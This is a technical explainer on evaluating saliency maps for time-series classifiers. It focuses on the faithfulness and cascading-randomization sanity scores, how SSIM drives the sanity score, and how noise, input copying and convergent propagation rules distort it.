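# Faithfulness and sanity scores for saliency maps of time-series models

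## Saliency maps on time series and why they need checking

A saliency map gives each part of an input a number for how much it mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The technique comes from image recognition, where the numbers form a heatmap over a photograph. A time series records one or more quantities at successive moments, and its saliency map gives each measurement a number called its relevance. People who use neural networks to analyze heart traces or machine vibrations want these maps because the networks have too many parameters for anyone to follow.

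Much of this work uses two datasets of engine noise, FordA and FordB, as test cases. *Transformation Based Ensembles for Time Series Classification*, by Bagnall, Davis and colleagues, describes both datasets, which come from a competition at the 2008 IEEE World Congress on Computational Intelligence. Each recording has 500 measurements, and the task is to tell whether an automotive subsystem has a certain symptom. In FordB, the training recordings come from typical operating conditions and the test recordings from noisy ones.

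Suppose a network gives a FordB recording a probability of 0.9 for the symptom, and a saliency map highlights steps 210 to 260. The map alone cannot show whether the network used those steps. A method that just highlighted the loudest fifty or so measurements might produce the same map, and it would do so for any network, trained or untrained.

### Notation

The symbols here follow *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022), which brought the faithfulness and sanity scores together for time series. A multivariate series $X = [X^1, \dots, X^H]$ has $H$ channels, one for each sensor or quantity, and each channel $X^i = (x_1^i, \dots, x_T^i)$ has $T$ time steps. A series with $H = 1$ is univariate, such as a FordB recording, which has $T = 500$.

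A classifier $m$ with $C$ classes computes a score $P^c(X)$ for each class $c$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, all positive and adding up to 1:

$$m^c(X) = \frac{e^{P^c(X)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{P^k(X)}}$$

The saliency map $M^c(X)$ is an array with the same shape as the input, $H$ by $T$. Its entry $r_t^i$ is the relevance of channel $i$ at step $t$ for class $c$. When there are several models, a subscript identifies the model, as in $M_m^c(X)$. Each map is specific to one input, one class and one model, so changing any of them may change the map.

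### Nine ways to compute a map

Löffler and colleagues compare nine post-hoc methods, which explain a trained network without changing it. The methods are gradient-based, propagation-based or perturbation-based.

The simplest gradient-based method, Gradient, sets the relevance $r_t^i$ to $\partial P^c / \partial x_t^i$, the rate at which the class score changes when that measurement changes slightly. It takes little compute, but its maps are noisy, and it can give almost no relevance to an important measurement if the class score has levelled off around the current input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input (60 in the experiments of Löffler and colleagues), each with different random noise added.

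Integrated Gradients deals with the levelling-off by looking at more than one point. It starts from a baseline input $\hat{X}$, for example all zeros, moves in a straight line to $X$, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$r_t^i = (x_t^i - \hat{x}_t^i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P^c}{\partial x_t^i}\bigg|_{\hat{X} + s(X - \hat{X})} ds$$

The relevances then sum to $P^c(X) - P^c(\hat{X})$, a property called completeness. The user chooses the baseline, and this choice affects the map.

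The other gradient-based methods alter the backward pass or cut it short. Guided Backpropagation alters it at the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and output zero for the rest. The ordinary gradient is already zero where a unit's input was negative, and Guided Backpropagation also sets it to zero where the gradient itself is negative. This makes the maps look cleaner, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the method cannot show inputs that count against a class. GradCAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, a layer that slides small filters along the series. It weights each of that layer's output channels by its average gradient, adds them up, keeps the positive part and stretches the result to $T$ steps, so its maps are coarse. Guided GradCAM restores fine detail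 by multiplying the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, point by point.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is the only propagation-based method of the nine. It starts with the network's output as the relevance and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with relevance 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below, they get 0.4 and 0.2. LRP is closely related to the gradient methods. Wang and colleagues report that a common variant of LRP equals the gradient times the input, up to a scaling factor and ignoring numerical stability.

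Perturbation-based methods need no access to the network's internals. LIME changes the input in many random ways, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the results; the regression weights are the relevances. Kernel SHAP works similarly but chooses its weighting so that the result estimates Shapley values. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. Both methods take a lot of computation, and users often save time by treating neighbouring steps as one. Löffler and colleagues did this with LIME on recordings of 150 steps, assigning one relevance value to each group of three neighbouring steps.

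### Why looking at the map is not enough

Integrated Gradients has a built-in partial check called completeness. *Engine Fault Detection*, an undated tutorial for the explanation toolkit AIX360, uses it as the numerical test of a map computed for one FordA recording and a transformer, a type of neural network. The relevances should add up to the difference between the network's output for the recording and its output for a flat line at the recording's mean. This test catches a badly approximated integral, but it cannot show that the relevance is at the right time steps, because shuffling the map's 500 values along the time axis would not change the sum. More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that a map has as many unknowns as the input has features, while one prediction supplies only one equation.

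The remaining option is to judge the maps by eye, which is unreliable even for images. Löffler and colleagues, citing a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, warn that some methods highlight the edges in a photograph but are insensitive to the network's parameters. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) cites the same study for its analysis of a minimal network with one convolutional layer, in which Integrated Gradients can reduce to an edge detector. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network recognized the bird, when the map only shows the edges in the photograph.

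A viewer can check whether a saliency map of a photograph highlights the bird, but to most people one highlighted stretch of engine noise looks much like another. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) observe that people understand a picture or a text at once but are not used to reading a signal plotted against time. They suspect that judging explanations by eye has less potential for time series. In *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification*, Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023) class raw time series as "non-intelligible" data, pointing to noise, sensor errors and arbitrary cuts between segments.

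An experiment by Kechris and colleagues shows that a saliency map can be hard to read even when we know exactly how the model works. They built a small network by hand to sort cosine waves into two classes, with frequencies scattered around 1 Hz in one class and around 4 Hz in the other. The network has two filters, one that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one that passes those above. A ReLU and an average over time then measure how much of the signal got through each filter. When they applied Integrated Gradients to the time steps, relevance rose and fell periodically along the wave, and a reader could hardly have guessed from this that the network sorts by frequency. When they applied a version of the method to the frequency components, it marked the 1 Hz component for an input of the first class and the 4 Hz component for an input of the second. The time-domain map contained no calculation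 error, so a map that is hard to read may still describe the network correctly.

### What the model uses, what separates the classes, what a person expects

A saliency map is meant to show only which inputs a trained network relies on, called its predictive features. Much of the confusion over these maps comes from failing to distinguish those features from the features that separate the classes in the data, which the network may or may not have found, and from the places where a person looking at the map expects the evidence to be.

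A good part of what separates the classes in FordB probably runs through the whole recording rather than sitting in any one stretch. Bagnall and colleagues plotted example recordings and saw little temporal correlation within each class, so recordings with the symptom do not share an obvious shape at a fixed place. The winning entry in the competition, with an error of 14%, used autocorrelations, which measure how strongly values a given number of steps apart vary together. The runner-up, at 16%, used the power spectrum, which measures how strongly each frequency is present. The best of the eight classifiers that Bagnall and colleagues ran on the raw measurements got about 30% wrong.

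Schlegel and colleagues caution that a classifier may not use the characteristics that distinguish the classes in the data. The better of the two network types that Löffler and colleagues trained on FordB reached an accuracy of about 79%, against 86% for the competition winner. That accuracy does not show whether the network had learned a rough version of the spectrum or relied on something else. An engineer, meanwhile, might expect a knock at one moment of the engine's cycle and so be pleased to see a map that highlights one short stretch.

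Wang and colleagues recall an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. If most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, snow did separate the classes in those data, even though it isn't a feature of either animal. A saliency map that marked the snow would have described the model correctly, even though an inaccurate map that marked the animal's muzzle would have looked more plausible.

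When a map and an expert disagree, either the map misrepresents the network or the network relies on something it should not. Kechris and colleagues list telling these two errors apart among the major challenges in evaluating maps. Agreement also needs checking, though it is seldom checked. Löffler and colleagues warn that tests comparing a map with a box a person has drawn around the expected evidence can fail to measure whether the map captures the model's behaviour. These tests can also hide spurious correlations of the "clever Hans" kind, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face.

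### Two questions to ask of the model

The faithfulness and sanity scores test the map against the network rather than against the expert's expectation. Faithfulness measures whether the inputs with high relevance drive the prediction. For the engine recording, one would replace steps 210 to 260 with neutral values and see whether the probability of 0.9 falls. Sanity measures whether the map depends on what the network has learned. To test this, one overwrites the network's parameters with random values, layer by layer, and computes the map again. If the same steps still have high relevance once the parameters are random, their relevance in the original map had little to do with the training.

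The faithfulness test and the randomization test cannot replace each other. The method that colours the loudest measurements, for example, will score well on faithfulness if the network relies on loud stretches, and only the randomization test shows that the method does not use the network. A map can also change completely when the parameters change and still mark the wrong inputs for the trained network.

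Both tests existed before 2022. The sanity check came from Adebayo and colleagues' work on images. Melis and Jaakkola proposed a perturbation test of faithfulness in 2018, and Schlegel's group adapted the idea to time series in 2019. Löffler and colleagues combined the two tests as a first filter for time-series maps. They advise practitioners to compute both scores before any others and to avoid maps that score low on either because, they argue, such maps do not reflect the model's behaviour. Their framework also scores sensitivity to class, robustness to small changes in the input, stability across recordings of one class, and localization within labelled segments.

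The order matters because some of those further scores presuppose the first two. A map can fall inside the segment that an annotator labelled and still be unfaithful, and its good localization may then hide the fact that the network has learned a shortcut. Löffler and colleagues found no high correlation between any two scores in their 729 experiments, which covered six classification datasets and a set of recordings from an electric screwdriver. A good sanity score therefore gives little reason to expect a good faithfulness score.

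## The sanity score: comparing maps before and after the model's parameters are randomized

The sanity score comes from a test that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They explain the idea with a model that has only two inputs and two parameters:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The gradient map of this model is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every input. Suppose training produced $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, so the first input has far more relevance than the second. If we replace the parameters with the random values 0.2 and -1.5, the map becomes (0.2, -1.5), and the second input now has the larger relevance. A method that returned (3, 0.1) both times could not have been using the parameters, which contain everything the model has learned.

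Nobody knows what the correct map looks like for a deep network, so the test only checks whether the map changes when the parameters do. Adebayo and colleagues randomize the parameters in three ways. Full randomization compares the trained network with one that has the same architecture but entirely random parameters. Cascading randomization randomizes one layer at a time, from the output layer to the input, until the whole network is random. Independent randomization randomizes a single layer and keeps the trained values in all the others, which shows how much the map depends on that layer alone.

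They also propose a test that shuffles the training labels instead of randomizing the parameters. The experimenter trains a second network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it can do only by memorizing them, and then compares the two networks' maps for the same test inputs. On FordB, this would mean randomly reassigning the symptom labels among the engine recordings. If a method gives the same map for both networks, the map cannot explain anything about how the recordings relate to the symptom. This test requires training a second network for each one tested, and Löffler and colleagues base their sanity score on cascading randomization alone.

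### Results on images

Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They randomized Inception v3 in 17 blocks. They drew the random values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

They measured the similarity of two maps by the Spearman rank correlation of the relevances, which depends only on their order, and by the same correlation of their absolute values. For the ImageNet maps they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps window by window, and a correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the direction of the edges in each patch.

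"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that Gradient and GradCAM pass its sanity checks, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail. One example uses a network trained on X-rays from a challenge on estimating children's bone age. The Guided Backpropagation map for the trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

Integrated Gradients and the plain product of gradient and input fell in between. The bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation remained high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the sign of the relevance matters.

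Whether GradCAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it as sensitive to the parameters, but GradCAM's maps for Inception v3 clustered with those of the two Guided methods at the high end of the SSIM scores. This matters for time series because Löffler and colleagues kept only SSIM.

The result for the Guided methods needs a correction. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that they confirmed a bug in the original code, which had kept both methods' maps from changing even when the layers near the input were random. In their own runs, the Guided Backpropagation map still did not change when they randomized the last layer. These results support a narrower claim than the original, that Guided Backpropagation ignores the later layers but not every layer. The bug may also have affected the X-ray comparison, in which every layer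 was random.

### The score for time series

Löffler and colleagues turn the cascading test into a single number for a method, a network and a dataset. The computation goes as follows.

1. Compute the map $M_m^c(X)$ of the trained network $m$ for a sample $X$ and a class $c$.
2. Replace the weights and biases of the output layer with random values. Call the resulting network $m_1$ and compute its map for the same sample and the same class.
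3. Randomize the next layer down as well, which gives $m_2$, and compute the map again. Continue until all $L$ layers are random.
4. Compute the SSIM between the original map and each of the $L$ new ones.
5. Average these $L$ values, average again over the $N$ samples in the dataset $D$, and change the sign.

$$S_{\text{Sanity}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{X \in D} \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \text{SSIM}\big(M_m^c(X),\, M_{m_i}^c(X)\big)$$

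Löffler and colleagues prefer the cascade to randomizing single layers because the network's predictions then worsen more or less continuously until they are no better than chance. The class $c$ stays fixed throughout. A half-random network may well predict another class for the same recording, and switching to that class could change the map for a reason unrelated to the test. They include the minus sign so that a higher value means a better map on all six of their scores.

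SSIM itself comes from a 2004 paper on image quality by Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and colleagues. To apply it to a single channel, one slides a short window along both maps. Let $a$ and $b$ be the relevances that the two maps have inside the window, with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$. Then

$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + k_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + k_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + k_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + k_2)}$$

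where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small positive constants that prevent division by zero. The SSIM of the two maps is the average over all window positions. The factors with $\mu$ compare the level of relevance in the window, and the factors with $\sigma$ compare its shape. With several channels, one can do this channel by channel and average the results. A two-dimensional window over the whole array, as for an image, would also mix neighbouring channels, whose order is usually arbitrary.

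In an invented window of five steps, the original relevances are (0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0), with a peak in the middle. If randomization halves the peak's height but leaves its place and shape unchanged, SSIM is 0.64 (ignoring the constants). If randomization instead moves the peak one step to the right without changing its height, giving (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2), SSIM is about 0.07. In a window this short, moving a peak by one step lowers SSIM almost as much as replacing the map with an unrelated one.

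SSIM depends on the height of the maps, so scaling matters. A random network can easily have gradients ten times smaller than the trained network's. A map that shrank tenfold but was otherwise unchanged would have an SSIM of about 0.04, and its method would appear to have reacted strongly to the parameters. Adebayo and colleagues avoid this by first scaling every map to between -1 and 1. The formula for the sanity score does not include this step, so anyone who computes the score should scale the maps first and report how.

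### Reading the scale

Two identical maps have an SSIM of 1, so a method that returned the same map at every stage would have a sanity score of -1, the worst value. Two unrelated maps have an SSIM of about 0. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by comparing the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, using a window of 5, and got an average SSIM of 0.0003. A "high" sanity score is therefore one near 0, and nearly all scores in practice are negative.

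Take an invented network with four layers, one recording and two saliency methods:

| Layers with random parameters | SSIM with original map, method A | SSIM with original map, method B |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Top two | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Top three | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.8375 | 0.125 |
| **Sanity score** | **-0.8375** | **-0.125** |

Method A's map is almost the same after all the network's parameters have been randomized, so it depends very little on the training. Method B's map changes a good deal once the output layer is randomized, and after two more layers it hardly resembles the original.

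Because the score is an average, it doesn't show which layers affected the map when they were randomized. SSIM values of 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.10 give a score of -0.55, and so do four values of 0.55. In the first case, the map barely depends on the top half of the network, including the layer that computes the class scores, but depends heavily on the bottom half. Guided Backpropagation has roughly this pattern in the runs of Sixt and colleagues. The $L$ values are therefore worth plotting before they are averaged.

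The sanity score can also be above 0. If the relevance in each window averages about zero and randomization inverts the map, SSIM is close to -1 and the sanity score is close to +1. This is hardly better than a score of 0, since the same time steps still stand out. Sixt and colleagues saw this inversion for some methods when they randomized the last layer, so they also computed SSIM with the inverted map and kept the larger value. The formula of Löffler and colleagues does not correct for inversion.

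Maps that are mostly flat cause the opposite problem. Where both maps are zero, only the constants remain in the formula, and SSIM is 1. Suppose the map of a 500-step recording has relevance at 50 steps and is zero everywhere else, and randomization moves the relevance to 50 different steps. Both maps are zero at the other 400 steps, so their SSIM is about 0.8 although they share no relevant steps. A reader would wrongly conclude from the score of -0.8 that the method does not depend on the parameters. This may partly explain why GradCAM, whose smooth maps hardly vary within a small window, looked so insensitive on SSIM in the image experiments.

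A map can easily score near 0 without any connection to the network. Löffler and colleagues also scored maps of random relevances, which did well on sanity because two random maps don't resemble each other. Citing Yona and Greenfeld, they note that the test's outcome depends on the data distribution.

### Why Guided Backpropagation barely reacts

A map can stay the same during the cascade partly because the top layers are randomized first. The recording still passes through the trained lower layers, where every neuron has the same value as before and every ReLU is open or closed as before. In these layers, only the signal that comes back down from the output changes. If a method makes little use of that signal, its map will stay the same.

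The theory for Guided Backpropagation starts from a small random network with one hidden layer. Neuron $k$ in that layer has the weight vector $u_k$ and contributes to the class score with weight $v_k$. The ordinary gradient is the sum of $v_k u_k$ over the active neurons, those with $u_k \cdot X > 0$. Because the weights are random, about half the $v_k$ are negative, so the terms largely cancel and the map looks like noise.

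Guided Backpropagation discards the terms with negative $v_k$. The remaining vectors all have positive weights, and each has a positive component along the input $X$ because only active neurons contribute. When there are many neurons, the components perpendicular to $X$ cancel, so the sum points along $X$ and the map is a copy of the input.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, conclude that Guided Backpropagation essentially just partially recovers the image, which is unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove a similar result under weaker assumptions. They say the earlier proof requires normally distributed weights, while theirs requires only that the weights favour no direction.

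Zheng and colleagues then measured the effect in VGG16, a 16-layer image network, using the cosine similarity between the map and the photograph. They started with the ordinary gradient and switched to the Guided Backpropagation rule one layer at a time, from the top down. The map resembled the photograph more closely as more layers used the rule.

Guided Backpropagation maps resembled the input image more closely with random weights than with trained ones. With the trained network, the maps lost the leaves and branches in the background and kept the outline of the bird. Training therefore has some effect on the map, which is why the map recovers only part of the image. On a time series, the map would likely follow the waveform or its sharpest changes. Guided GradCAM multiplies by a Guided Backpropagation map, so it inherits much of the same structure.

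In another experiment, which bears on how to read a low sanity score, Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them. In the fully connected layer, for instance, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. The maps lost much of their content. So these maps can change when the upper layers change, but randomizing the weights happens to preserve the mechanism that copies the input.

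The random distribution also mattered. Weights drawn uniformly between -1 and 1 gave maps that resembled the photograph much less than those from normally distributed weights. Adebayo and colleagues had found no difference between normal and uniform weights, but they compared maps with other maps rather than with the input. Reporting the distribution along with the sanity score would be sensible.

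### Propagation rules that converge to one map

Another reason some versions of LRP are insensitive is how they treat negative contributions. For example, if a neuron with relevance 1 received contributions of 3 and -1, the basic rule divides each by their sum, 2, and passes down 1.5 and -0.5. The $z^+$ rule, also called LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$, ignores negative contributions and passes down 1 and 0.

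Under the $z^+$ rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, except in some special cases, such as matrices with a column of zeros. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so it produces the same map, up to a scaling factor, whatever the relevance at the top layer.

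A small invented example makes this visible. Let every layer have two neurons and the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts on the left neuron, (1, 0), it becomes (0.7, 0.3) one layer down and (0.575, 0.425) after four layers. If it all starts on the right neuron, (0, 1), it becomes (0.4, 0.6) and then (0.567, 0.433). The two results differ clearly after one layer but are almost the same after four. Randomizing the output layer changes only the starting point, so it can hardly change the map.

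Real networks have far more neurons and a different matrix in each layer, but convergence can still be fast. In a simulation by Sixt and colleagues, random non-negative matrices converged after seven multiplications, to within the computer's numerical precision. They then sent pairs of random relevance vectors down through trained networks and measured how closely each pair lined up. In a network with only six layers, the median cosine similarity under the $z^+$ rule was above 0.999999. Convergence therefore doesn't require a deep network, which matters for time series because the classifiers of Löffler and colleagues have between four and eight main convolutional layers.

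As the theorem predicts, the methods that converge failed the sanity check on VGG-16: their maps had an SSIM close to 1 even after Sixt and colleagues had randomized some convolutional layers. Gradient-based methods and methods that treat the network as a black box, such as LIME, do not have this problem, because they never multiply a chain of non-negative matrices. DeepLIFT, a propagation method that lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, did not converge either.

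Zheng and colleagues dispute the theorem's scope. It does not cover Guided Backpropagation, whose matrices can have negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues describe that method's failure as different. Zheng and colleagues also argue that changes to the top layers should not affect a rank-one map, and they cite their experiment with zeroed weights as evidence against the rank-one explanation. They treat the $z^+$ rule and Guided Backpropagation as two cases of one mechanism that copies the input.

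The architecture can also make two maps alike. In the minimal network of Adebayo and colleagues, for example, Integrated Gradients can reduce to an edge detector. In a one-dimensional version, with one filter of three weights followed by a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a time step is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. It can therefore take at most eight values, and it changes only where the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs changes, for example at a sudden jump in the signal. A random filter would have different gradient values but could still mark the same jump.

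### The low score of LRP and the high score of Integrated Gradients

Löffler and colleagues report consistently high sanity for Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP, but the maps of Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM and LRP often stayed similar after randomization. Copying of the input may explain the result for the Guided methods. The rank-one theorem does not cover the LRP result, because it is about the $z^+$ rule and they used the epsilon rule.

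The epsilon rule is the basic rule with a small number $\epsilon$ added to the denominator for numerical stability. Let $h_i$ be the value of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ the relevance of neuron $j$. Then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k h_k w_{kj} + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

Löffler and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-9}$, so it has almost no effect unless the sum is extremely close to zero. The theorem doesn't apply to the rule because the rule keeps negative contributions.

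This is the variant of LRP that Wang and colleagues equate with the gradient times the input. The two are equal in a plain ReLU network without biases. If the relevance of each neuron $j$ is its value times the gradient of the class score at that neuron, $R_j = h_j g_j$, then for an active neuron the sum in the denominator is $h_j$, which cancels the $h_j$ in $R_j$. This leaves $R_i = h_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$, where the sum runs over the active neurons. That sum is the gradient at neuron $i$, so $R_i = h_i g_i$, and the same form holds in each layer down to the input. For this reason, Sixt and colleagues class the basic rule as a gradient-based method, and it did not converge in their measurements.

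The theory of Zheng and colleagues does not fill the gap, because they use "LRP" to mean only the $z^+$ rule. Löffler and colleagues do not use plain ReLU networks. Their Fully Convolutional Network normalizes the values after each convolution, and their Temporal Convolutional Network has residual blocks, in which the signal takes two paths whose relevances must be added together. In such networks the epsilon rule may differ from gradient times input, and the theory does not establish by how much.

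Multiplying the gradient by the input may also keep a map similar after the parameters are randomized. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random vectors and multiplied them point by point with an image, the image's structure dominated the product. The effect is strongest for sparse inputs such as handwritten digits, because the black background is zero and stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

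But Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the input when the baseline is all zeros, as it was for Löffler and colleagues, and its sanity score was high. Multiplication by the input therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce a low score. Engine noise has no blank background, which may be why the input dominates less there than in pictures of digits. That would help explain why Integrated Gradients scored high, but it would make LRP's low score harder to explain.

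Neither Löffler and colleagues nor the theoretical papers explain the difference. Löffler and colleagues write that their sanity results replicate those of Adebayo and colleagues, and that methods with low sanity highlight features that a random network might also extract. The replication holds for Gradient and the two Guided methods. It is doubtful for Integrated Gradients, which Adebayo and colleagues placed between passing and failing. Adebayo and colleagues did not list LRP among the methods that pass or fail, although they plotted the behaviour of LRP's epsilon rule on handwritten digits in an appendix.

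One possible cause is division by a number close to zero. Suppose a neuron's two inputs contribute 1 and -0.999, which add up to 0.001, and a bias of 0.5 keeps the neuron active. If the software leaves the bias out of the denominator, the rule passes 1,000 times the neuron's relevance to one input and -999 times to the other. A few such neurons could produce maps that are nearly flat except for isolated spikes, and mostly flat maps get high SSIM similarity scores.

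This is a conjecture, but testing it would take little work. One could compute the plain product of gradient and input on the same networks and score it with the same code. If this product scored close to Integrated Gradients, LRP's low score would probably come from how the epsilon rule handles biases, normalization and residual blocks. If it scored as low as LRP, the difference would more likely come from Integrated Gradients averaging gradients along the path, which LRP does not do.

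## When the sanity score misleads

A method can get a good sanity score just because its maps are noisy. It can also get a bad one because the randomized network still works much like the trained one. The score also depends on choices its formula leaves open, such as how to scale the maps.

### Why noise scores well

Imagine a method that ignores both the recording and the network and fills the map with new random numbers each time. Its map for the trained network is independent of its map for a randomized one, so the expected covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ in each window is zero. The second factor of SSIM then becomes

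$$\frac{k_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + k_2}$$

and the first factor is never above 1. If the random numbers lie evenly between 0 and 1, each variance is about 0.083. With $k_2 = 0.0009$, a common choice for maps in that range, the SSIM is at most about 0.005. The method gets a sanity score of practically 0, although its maps contain no information about anything.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that zero covariance gives the best possible result under fairly general conditions. When the window means are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, zero covariance minimizes the expected size of the SSIM. They prove similar results for the Spearman rank correlation and the squared difference between normalized maps, so switching to either measure does not solve the problem.

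The random method scores well only if the software draws new numbers for each map. If the code resets the random seed every time, the noise is identical at every stage of the cascade, SSIM is always 1, and the method scores -1. Seeds also matter for SmoothGrad, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which draw random numbers. A simple control is to compute the trained network's map twice with different seeds. If the SSIM between those two maps is only 0.4, an SSIM of 0.35 after randomization is weak evidence that the method depends on the parameters.

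Real maps are seldom pure noise, but a moderate amount is enough to distort the score. Suppose a map consists of a fixed pattern with variance $\sigma_s^2$, which has nothing to do with the network, plus new noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. Two such maps have covariance $\sigma_s^2$, and each has variance $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2$. If we ignore the constants and any difference in the means,

$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

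Without noise, the sanity score is -1. It rises to -0.5 when the noise has the same variance as the pattern and to -0.1 when the noise has nine times that variance. The network has no influence on the map in any of these cases.

Gradient maps contain a lot of this kind of noise. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradients in ReLU networks behave statistically like noise. They add that gradient times input has the same problem, as do Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to a lesser degree. In their image experiments, the squared difference for Gradient and Integrated Gradients was close to 2, the value expected for two independent maps with mean zero. They regard this as a sign of noise, but a noise-free method whose map changed completely would also reach 2.

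The four methods with consistently high sanity in the experiments of Löffler and colleagues were Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Noise may have raised their scores, since the first two use gradients and the other two use random sampling.

### Smoothing the maps first

If noise inflates the score, one remedy is to remove it before comparing the maps. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose a version called Smooth MPRT, after "model parameter randomisation test", their name for the cascading test. They make $n$ copies of the input, add different Gaussian noise $\eta_j$ to each, and average the maps of the copies. They do this for the trained network and for the randomized one, and compare the two averages:

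$$\text{SSIM}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_m^c(X+\eta_j),\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_{m_i}^c(X+\eta_j)\right)$$

They tried this with seven saliency methods on ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18. With 50 copies, SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods, so their sanity scores got worse. Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule hardly changed. Using more copies, up to 300, made little further difference.

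After smoothing, the largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This confirms that noise had improved the gradient methods' scores, but it explains only a small part of their lead, since roughly nine-tenths of the gap remained.

Smoothing has drawbacks too. It requires computing 50 maps instead of one and choosing how much noise to add. Hedström and colleagues set the noise level relative to the range of the input and warn that it may be hard to tune in some fields, such as climate data. They also point out that noise in a map is arguably part of the method's output. An engineer who looks at the raw Gradient map sees that noise, so a score for the smoothed map evaluates a map the engineer never saw. For Gradient, the smoothed map is essentially a SmoothGrad map.

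A method can also pass a sanity check because its maps have been altered. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduces "competition among labels", which uses the gradients of all the class scores to set the relevance of some features to zero. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass the checks of Adebayo and colleagues. The change may make the maps more accurate, as the paper suggests, but in a random network the outcome of the competition at each input point is presumably close to chance, so the zeroing alone would make that network's map less similar to the trained network's.

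### When a random network highlights the same features

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the test because of the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to it because the rest of the picture is blank. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were highly sensitive to the parameters.

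They describe this as confounding. The task determines which images we test and also what the trained network has learned, so a comparison on one task cannot isolate the effect of the network on the map. Their remedy is to consider every task $t$ in which the image $X$ could occur, and to average the difference between the maps of the network $m_t$ trained on that task and a random network $m'$:

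$$\Lambda(X) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid X)\,\big(M_{m_t}(X) - M_{m'}(X)\big)$$

The original test is the special case in which $t$ covers only natural tasks, such as recognizing the digit. Yona and Greenfeld add artificial tasks. In the simplest, they delete the bottom half of each digit with probability one half, and the network must tell whole digits from damaged ones. A whole digit can occur in both this task and ordinary digit recognition. The Guided Backpropagation map of a network trained to detect the damage clearly differed from that of a random network.

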